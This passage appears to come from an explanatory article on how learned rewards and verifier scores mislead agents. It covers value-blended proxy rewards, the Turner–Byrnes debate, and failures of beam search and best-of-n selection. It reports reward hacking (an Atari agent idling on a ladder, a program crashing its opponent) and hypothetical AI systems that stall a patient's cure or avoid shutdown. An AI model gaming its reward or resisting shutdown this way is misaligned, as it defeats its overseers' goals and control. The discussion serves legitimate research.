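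2. The middle state is the instrumental goal and gives −1. The agent can stay there indefinitely or move on to the goal.
3. The goal gives M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the middle state and one at the goal. It earns 99 in 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst possible average is −1, which the agent gets by entering the middle state and staying there.

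Future rewards are not discounted and never end, so their sum is infinite. Marklund and colleagues therefore subtract the best average reward from each reward and measure value as the expected total of the differences. From the common state, the agent has a 1 in 100 chance per step of reaching the middle state, and it gives up 0.97 for each step it waits. The middle state is therefore worth 0.97/0.01, or about 97, more than the common state, and the goal is worth about 99 more.

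The table shows what happens as the blend increases, with the value of the common state set to zero.

| Reward the agent receives | Common | Middle | Goal | Average if it always moves | Average if it stays in the middle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 | 0.97 | −1 |
| 1% value | 0 | −0.02 | 99.99 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| 2% value | 0 | 0.96 | 99.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 3% value | 0 | 1.94 | 99.97 | 1.00 | 1.94 |

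Just above 2%, the policy that maximizes the proxy changes from the best policy under the true reward to the worst. The 3% proxy is off by less than 3 in the middle state and hardly at all elsewhere, and it still ranks the three states sensibly. But the agent can collect 1.94 on every step by staying one move from the goal, while going to the goal means waiting about another 100 steps.

Marklund and colleagues prove this in general. For any fixed minimum degree of blending β, however small, the best policy for the proxy earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof uses ε below β/3 and M above 9/β², which for a 3% blend means M above 10,000. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the example with M = 100 shows. For small ε and large M, the agent switches to staying in the middle at a blend of roughly ε + 1/M. With ε = 0.1 and M = 100, the agent can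 return to the goal much more often, so the switch happens at a blend of about 12%.

Adding the same values in potential-based form would do no harm. If the designer added any multiple of V*(s′) − V*(s) to the reward, staying in the middle state would earn nothing extra, and the extra rewards over a round trip would cancel. The problem comes from rewarding the agent for being in a valuable state rather than for the change in value.

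### How preferences produce a blend

Few designers would choose to use V* as a reward, but a common way of learning rewards can produce one that does this. People compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a program searches for the reward function that best explains their choices. It assumes that people are more likely to choose the clip with the higher total reward, but people also consider what will happen after the clip ends. Someone may choose vegetables over ice cream for their health, even though they dislike the taste.

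Marklund and colleagues assume that people add the value of the clip's last state to the rewards they see. Suppose each comparison is between two single steps from the same state s₀, one to s₁ and the other to s₂. The reward at s₀ is the same for both, so the probability that a person prefers the step to s₁ is

σ( V*(s₁) − V*(s₂) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in score into a probability. The program tries to match these choices with σ( r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₂) ). With unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the only perfect match is r̂ = V* plus a constant, which is a blend of 100%.

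In the three-state example, people would almost always prefer stepping into the middle state to staying in the common state, because the middle state is worth 97 more. The program would learn that the middle state is itself rewarding. Marklund and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the worst possible one even for modest M. With ε = 0.01, any M above about 1.01 is enough. Longer clips show more of the actual rewards, so the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value. Less value is mixed in, but the earlier theorem suggests that even a small amount could be harmful.

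The optimal advantage of an action is r + γV*(s′) − V*(s), averaged over the possible next states. It measures how much worse the action is than the best one, which may be closer to what people have in mind when they judge behaviour. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and colleagues noted in 2024 that using the optimal advantage as the reward preserves the best policy, as one would expect of potential-based shaping with Φ = V*. But agents performed poorly on a set of tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage, possibly because errors in the approximation need not cancel around a loop.

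### Where blending does harm

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to blending:

- some states give a high reward but the agent can't visit them often;
- some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

The agent would have little reason to wait near the goal if it could return there at once. It can collect the extra rewards only if it can stay in the middle state or keep coming back to it.

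The clearest practical case that Marklund and colleagues give comes from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can do so only once, but it can stand on the top rung indefinitely. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed the ladder, and the trained agent stayed at the top. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved back and forth below a window instead of jumping up to catch a suspect. Marklund and colleagues think part of that behaviour had a different cause, because the learned reward also seemed to be high for near misses.

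They also describe two hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn that it's good when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, a normal early step in treatment. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist, so a policy that maximises the learned reward might repeat this step indefinitely. In the second, the designer wants a system to shut down, but the learned reward function rewards steps towards shutdown. The system then gets more reward by staying on and repeating those steps.

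The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They also expect that real learned rewards won't exactly match their definition of a blend. The Atari case shows that the mechanism can occur, but not how often preference learning produces it. An overseer would probably notice an agent standing on a ladder or a patient who never progresses. Marklund and colleagues accept this but worry that fixing one such behaviour may only lead the agent to the next instrumental goal.

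### Rewards used in planning and rewards used in training

An agent can use a reward while choosing actions or only during training. Sorg and colleagues' planners use it at every decision, adding up the rewards they predict for each possible sequence of actions. Policy gradient training uses the reward to adjust a policy's parameters, and the policy then chooses actions without it.

In the three-state example with a 3% blend, suppose the agent has settled in the middle state and the designer then corrects the reward. A planner that consults the reward moves on to the goal at its next decision, while a trained policy stays where it is until further training changes it. If someone instead adds a button that gives a huge proxy reward, a planner presses it as soon as its model of the world includes the button. A trained policy has no particular tendency to press it, because it has never been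 rewarded for doing so.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) bases an argument on this second kind of agent. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Turner disputes the common expectation that capable agents trained by reinforcement learning will be reward optimizers, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these are usually about the task. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the training strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognise and collect rubbish. When the robot later learns what the button does, it has never acted for the sake of the button. It may even avoid pressing it, because doing so would change its tendencies and lead it to collect less rubbish.

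One objection is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the goal, and that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing creatures that care mainly about it. Another objection is that some learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest reward. The proofs require far more exploration than a real agent would do, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

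Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the world. In the essay, Turner also allows that some agents might come to value reward, probably as a weaker motive alongside others.

Even if Turner is right about what a trained agent pursues, a bad bonus can still strengthen the wrong behaviour during training. The bicycle agent rode in circles because training had rewarded that, and it didn't need to represent its reward to do so.

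Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argues that reinforcement learning and model-based search and planning will tend to produce agents with no concern for people if these methods become powerful enough to produce inventive long-term plans. A programmer has to write the reward as code, and nobody knows how to write a function about the real world whose maximum would be a good outcome. The algorithms also find strategies the programmer never considered. In one case, an evolutionary algorithm produced a program to play a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. The program won by default because it requested moves so far away that its opponent crashed.

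In response to the point that agents don't maximise their reward perfectly, Byrnes argues that an agent with mixed goals, or goals that differ from its reward, is just as dangerous if concern for people isn't among them. Byrnes also describes a second kind of failure, in which a learned value function misjudges a plan unlike any in its training. Choosing the plan with the highest estimate makes such errors more likely, as in Q-learning.

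The two arguments conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly concern different systems. Byrnes observes that discussions in Turner's tradition often assume policy gradients without planning, and thinks this is one reason the two sides talk past each other. Byrnes and Turner disagree more directly about what advanced agents will be like. Byrnes expects such agents to plan explicitly, because he thinks hard problems require foresight. Turner thinks the main lessons carry over to agents with a model of the world, though an agent's design will affect what it comes to value.

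The evidence on both sides is limited. Turner relies mainly on reasoning about how training works and on comparisons with people. Byrnes can point to many recorded cases of agents exploiting badly written rewards, but these come from games and simulations, so applying them to agents that endanger humanity requires extrapolation.

Both arguments also largely exclude language models. Turner had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Byrnes excludes language models because they still get most of their behaviour from imitating human text, but thinks the reinforcement learning that developers add makes them somewhat more ruthless.

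## Language models searching with a scoring model

A language model writes one piece of text at a time and picks each piece partly at random, so it can answer the same question in many ways. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) describes these answers as paths through a tree. A state is the question plus the reasoning steps written so far, and an edge adds one more step. A finished answer earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. For an agent that uses a browser or writes software, the edges are actions such as clicking a link or running a command.

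There are too many possible next steps to list, so the search samples a few from the language model and treats those as the successors. A verifier, usually a second trained model, scores each partial answer, and the search continues from those with high scores. The score is a heuristic that estimates the value of a partial answer, and it is inadmissible if it is too low for one that could still lead to a correct answer.

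### What the score predicts

Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested the two main kinds of verifier in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. An outcome value model estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to a correct final answer. It is trained on complete solutions labelled by whether the final answer was right. A process reward model predicts whether the steps themselves are correct.

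Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens, 5 of the pens are broken, and the problem is to find how many work. One partial answer begins with 3 × 12 = 36 and another with 3 + 5 = 8. Both calculations are correct, so a process reward model may rate them equally. An outcome value model should score the first higher, because the second doesn't help reach the answer.

An outcome value model is trained on the attempts of one particular language model. If a partial answer has a correct continuation but the language model finds it only one time in five, V* is 1 but the value model is trained to predict 0.2. Even with no training error, the value model is therefore inadmissible, because it underestimates V*. The 0.2 estimate may still be more useful to a program that can try only a few continuations.

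The two kinds overlap in practice. Yu, Li and Wang trained their process reward models on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset's step labels come from sampling many continuations from each step, so the labels also reflect eventual success. Many researchers now use "process reward model" for any verifier that scores partial answers.

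### Step-level beam search

The simplest widely used search keeps a fixed number of partial answers, b, and generates K candidates in each round.

1. Sample K first steps from the language model.
2. Score all K partial answers, keep the b with the highest scores and discard the rest.
3. Sample K/b next steps from each one kept, which gives K new partial answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all b answers are finished.

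With b = 8 and K = 64, the search discards 56 of 64 candidates in every round.

A* would keep those candidates on its open list and could return to them. Suppose three partial answers score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and only the third can lead to a correct answer. A best-first search expands the first two, and if all their successors score below 0.4, it turns to the third. Beam search with b = 2 has already deleted the third, so it must continue from the poor successors and can't reach a correct answer.

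The risk of losing every sound partial answer grows with the number of rounds. If each round has a 95% chance of keeping at least one sound partial answer, and the rounds are independent, one survives 10 rounds 60% of the time and 30 rounds 21% of the time. Yu, Li and Wang allowed up to 10 steps on their easier problems and 30 on the harder ones.

A wider beam helps only partly. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses a verifier with random errors. With a beam width b of 1, the search fails as soon as one dead end scores higher than every sound partial answer. With a larger b, it fails only if b dead ends do so in the same round.

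### Where A* theory applies

A*'s guarantee of a lowest-cost solution requires edge costs, recognisable goals and an admissible heuristic. Problems that involve deduction from fixed rules can meet all three requirements. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026) derives consistent heuristics from relaxed versions of such problems, and trains a language model with rewards that are highest when its reasoning follows the order in which A* would search.

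The steps in an ordinary maths question have no natural cost, because any correct answer is as good as another. A program can check whether an answer is finished, but not whether it is right. A trained verifier isn't guaranteed to be admissible, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats the learned values in searches by language-model agents as guidance only.

Some methods keep the form of A* anyway. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes one called Q*, in which g is the sum of the rewards for the steps so far and h is a learned estimate of future reward. In *A\*-Decoding*, Chatziveroglou (2025) sets h to 1 minus the verifier's score. When a step improves the score, g rises by the same amount. Otherwise, g stays the same.

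These definitions have an odd consequence. When the score improves, h falls by exactly as much as g rises, so f doesn't change. When the score gets worse, h rises and f rises with it. Therefore

f = h(start) + the sum of all drops in the verifier's score along the path.

If the score starts at 0.5, a partial answer that stays at 0.5 has f = 0.5. One that rises to 0.9 and then falls to 0.8 has f = 0.6, so the search expands the first one sooner. Since f never falls along a path, the first finished answer that the search removes from the open list has the lowest f in the sampled tree. A* theory guarantees that this answer has the smallest total drop in score, but not that it is the most likely to be correct.

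Even that guarantee fails in practice, because the program accepts only the first few partial answers that arrive at each depth (five in the experiments) and discards later ones regardless of their scores.

The method still worked well with weak language models. On 500 competition problems from MATH, Chatziveroglou compared it with sampling 64 complete answers and keeping the one the verifier scored highest. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the search raised accuracy from 51.4% to 64.4% and generated about 15% more text. With a stronger 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.2%, but the search generated 31% less text. A smaller verifier gave clearly worse results.

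### When search falls behind plain sampling

Yu, Li and Wang compared beam search with repeated sampling, which generates complete answers independently and discards none of them. They tested two 7-billion-parameter language models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on two problem sets, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished answer is correct, and averaged the results over three runs.

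With one finished answer, search was ahead with both kinds of verifier, and with process reward models it led by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K. With 32 finished answers, search was behind in every case. It trailed by about 10 points on GSM8K and 20 on MATH with outcome value models, and by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on MATH with process reward models.

The table gives search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH. In the last two rows, the training data left out the level being tested.

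| Problems | Outcome model, 1 answer | Outcome model, 32 answers | Process model, 1 answer | Process model, 32 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
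| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search did worst on hard and unfamiliar problems, where guidance should help most. Yu, Li and Wang suspect that errors and gaps in the Math-Shepherd labels made their process reward models weaker than the outcome reward models.

Comparing the methods at the same number of finished answers favors search, which generated roughly eight times as much text as repeated sampling because its beam kept one in eight candidates. Search's lead at one answer came partly from this extra generation. At 32 answers, search did worse than repeated sampling even though it still generated more text.

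To find the cause, they examined the problems left unsolved by searches with b = 8, K = 64 and outcome value models. They counted a partial answer as sound if at least one of several sampled continuations reached the correct answer, using 4 continuations on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. In 77% to 89% of failures, the language model had produced sound partial answers, but the search discarded all of them. In the rest, the model failed to produce any at some step. This test can misjudge partial answers, since a sound one can fail in every sampled continuation and a faulty one can reach the correct answer by luck.

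They also looked at the first round alone, with up to 256 candidates. With more candidates, more problems had at least one sound candidate, but the verifier's selections improved only slightly, levelled off or got worse. Most failures happened in rounds where few candidates were sound.

Coverage doesn't measure whether a program would pick the right answer, so it equals accuracy only where an exact check exists, as in formal theorem proving. Elsewhere the program still has to choose among the 32 answers, and repeated sampling could lose some of its advantage in that step.

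Results were closer in a comparison of final answers. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter maths model and its process reward model on 23 sets of problems.

| Method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Highest-scoring of 8 complete answers | 72.7% |
| Beam search, b = 4 | 71.9% |
| Best of 6 next steps each time, never going back | 71.6% |
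| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of 8 complete answers correct | 79.8% |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not significantly worse than choosing among complete answers, but they generated much more text. The correlation between a score and the final result was about 0.5 near the end of an answer and 0.37 ten steps earlier.

Greedy best-first search can return to partial answers it has set aside, and it did far worse than methods that can't. One likely reason is that it compares short partial answers with longer ones. Beam search compares only partial answers of the same length, so it doesn't matter if scores tend to rise or fall as an answer gets longer.

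Better scores can make backtracking worthwhile. Wang, Song and colleagues found that noisy scores made best-first search jump between paths and leave many unfinished. The search also wasted effort on duplicates such as "3 + 4 = 7" and "4 + 3 = 7". On GSM8K, it scored 82.4%, compared with 81.9% for the best of 10 complete answers, but generated three times as much text. Merging the duplicates raised accuracy to 83.6% and cut the text by nearly two thirds. When the search also averaged the scores of two verifiers, accuracy rose to 84.8%, with about as much text as the 10 complete answers.

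### Selecting too hard on an imperfect score

Best-of-n selection chooses the highest-scoring of n complete answers. It discards nothing until the end, so it avoids the irreversible errors of beam search. However, picking the highest of many noisy scores favours overestimates, as in Q-learning.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the verifier scores each 0.8. Another 49% are wrong and score 0.5. The remaining 1% are wrong but look convincing, and score 0.9. This verifier is good, since it scores the right answer higher in 98% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Best-of-n picks a right answer if the sample contains at least one right answer and no convincing wrong ones. The probability of this is 0.99ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ.

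| n | At least one right answer | Selected answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 94% | 90% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 92% |
| 16 | almost 100% | 85% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 53% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 8% |

The average score of the selected answer rises from 0.81 at n = 8 to 0.89 at n = 256, so anyone watching only the scores would see steady improvement.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, generalise this as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves, with means μ_c for right answers and μ_w for wrong ones, and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls towards zero. The highest wrong score catches up at around

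n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

If the means differ by 1, n* is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. Whether extra samples hurt can therefore depend on small differences in the verifier's highest scores, which average accuracy hardly reflects.

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2023. They found that answers with high scores from a reward model could do badly by the standard the model was meant to represent. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, report figures for a 3-billion-parameter language model and a general-purpose reward model. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Both models were small, so these figures don't show how soon a stronger scoring model would fail.

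### Current models and agents

The strongest models of 2026 also produce correct answers that a program then has to pick out from several attempts. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) cites results from Terminal-Bench 4, which tests agents that operate a computer through its command line. Counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, rather than scoring a single attempt, adds 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1.

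They then had models score their own answers. In an earlier version of the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro made eight attempts at each task and used its scores to select one. The share of tasks where it selected a successful attempt levelled off about 9 points below the share where at least one attempt succeeded. Scoring the attempts more often didn't close the gap.

To explain this, they consider pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the scoring puts a pair in the wrong order with probability p, then

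p = p² + p(1 − p),

where p² is the squared bias and p(1 − p) the variance. Averaging repeated scores makes the order more consistent, which pushes p towards 0 or 1. The variance disappears either way, but where p goes to 1, the scoring now prefers the wrong answer every time. In tests with two smaller models, Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining error as the amount of scoring grows.

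Their own method scores answers in random groups of four and averages several rounds. They also used it to guide a search with an open model of 20 billion parameters. After every 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), the search scored the unfinished answers and kept the best three quarters, a much milder cut than keeping one in eight. On 131 recent programming problems, this search beat its strongest competitor by 10 points. On competition maths problems that the model already solved well, it scored about the same as a search that uses the model's confidence. Scoring each partial answer three times instead of once added 2 to 6 points.

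Selection also helped when a program combined old answers into new ones. Increasing the pool from 8 answers to 128 lowered accuracy on the programming problems by 6 points, partly because rare mistakes spread from one round to the next. On one problem, 5.8% of the first answers called an unavailable tool, rising to 40% after ten rounds. Keeping only the better-scoring half after each round almost eliminated the mistake and raised accuracy on that problem from 40% to 87%.

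Going back can be harder for an agent than for a model writing an answer. A program can easily return to an earlier paragraph, but it can't unsend an email, so a tree search needs an environment it can copy or reset. The potential benefit of going back is also larger for agents. *Agent Alpha* (2026), which applies Monte Carlo tree search to agents that operate a computer, points out that an agent choosing one action after another can't go back and repair an error in time.

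*Explore Before Committing* (2026) observes that using a verifier to select a research agent's answer assumes something outside the model can check the candidates. If the question is about a future event, nothing can check them yet.

### Relying less on the score

Averaging several verifiers' scores reduces errors that the verifiers don't share, as it did for best-first search on GSM8K, but it can't remove an error that all of them make. *Whether or Where?* (2026) cites earlier work finding that ensembles of reward models reduce the exploitation of their errors but don't eliminate it. In a preliminary experiment, Buvanesh and colleagues reduced bias by having other models judge a small model's answers.

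Another approach is to penalize unusual answers. Yu, Wu and Block train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. They then subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the score, a form of the pessimism used in offline reinforcement learning. With 512 samples, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 81.1% on GSM8K and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. On BigBench-Hard, whose tasks were unfamiliar to the reward model, ignoring its score and choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error did better still, at 22.1%.

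Yu, Li and Wang tried choosing beam search candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores. At the most random setting they tried, a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 11% more likely to be picked than one with a score of 0. This kept a sound partial answer more often than taking the top eight did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on unfamiliar problems. If a fifth of 64 candidates are sound, eight random picks have a more than 80% chance of including a sound one, while the top eight may all share the same flaw. The measured gains are for single rounds, so they don't show how many more problems the whole search would solve.

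Joo and Klabjan's method keeps partial answers that score high and differ from one another. The method, which needs no retraining, improved guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the alternatives in 14 of 16 settings.

Stopping earlier can also help. Yano and colleagues fit two bell curves to the scores of the answers sampled so far, treat the higher-scoring group as the correct answers, and use n* to decide when to stop. This requires no answer key, but it depends on the higher-scoring group being the correct one.

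### Exact checkers

An exact checker solves the problem of choosing a final answer. In the example with the convincing wrong answers, it would reject them, and accuracy would equal the share of samples with at least one right answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Even at p = 1%, 500 attempts give a 99.3% chance of success. Yano and colleagues show that, with bell-shaped scores and an imperfect verifier, the chance of success approaches 100% much more slowly, if at all.

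Lean checks formal proofs. Tests do something similar for software, though a program can pass every test and still contain a bug. A Lean proof also establishes only the statement someone wrote in Lean, which may differ from the one they meant.

A search that uses a proof checker such as Lean still needs a heuristic, because the checker rejects invalid steps immediately but doesn't identify which valid steps lead to a proof. If the search keeps every partial proof and continues after each rejection, a bad estimate only slows the search down, and it will eventually find a proof if the tree is finite and contains one. Beam search with the same checker will never return an invalid proof, but a bad estimate can make it discard the only partial proof that could have been completed.

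Guided search works best where partial answers are easy to judge. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Once two numbers remain, there are at most six results to try. Xiang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which tree search on this game was nearly four times as efficient as sampling complete answers.
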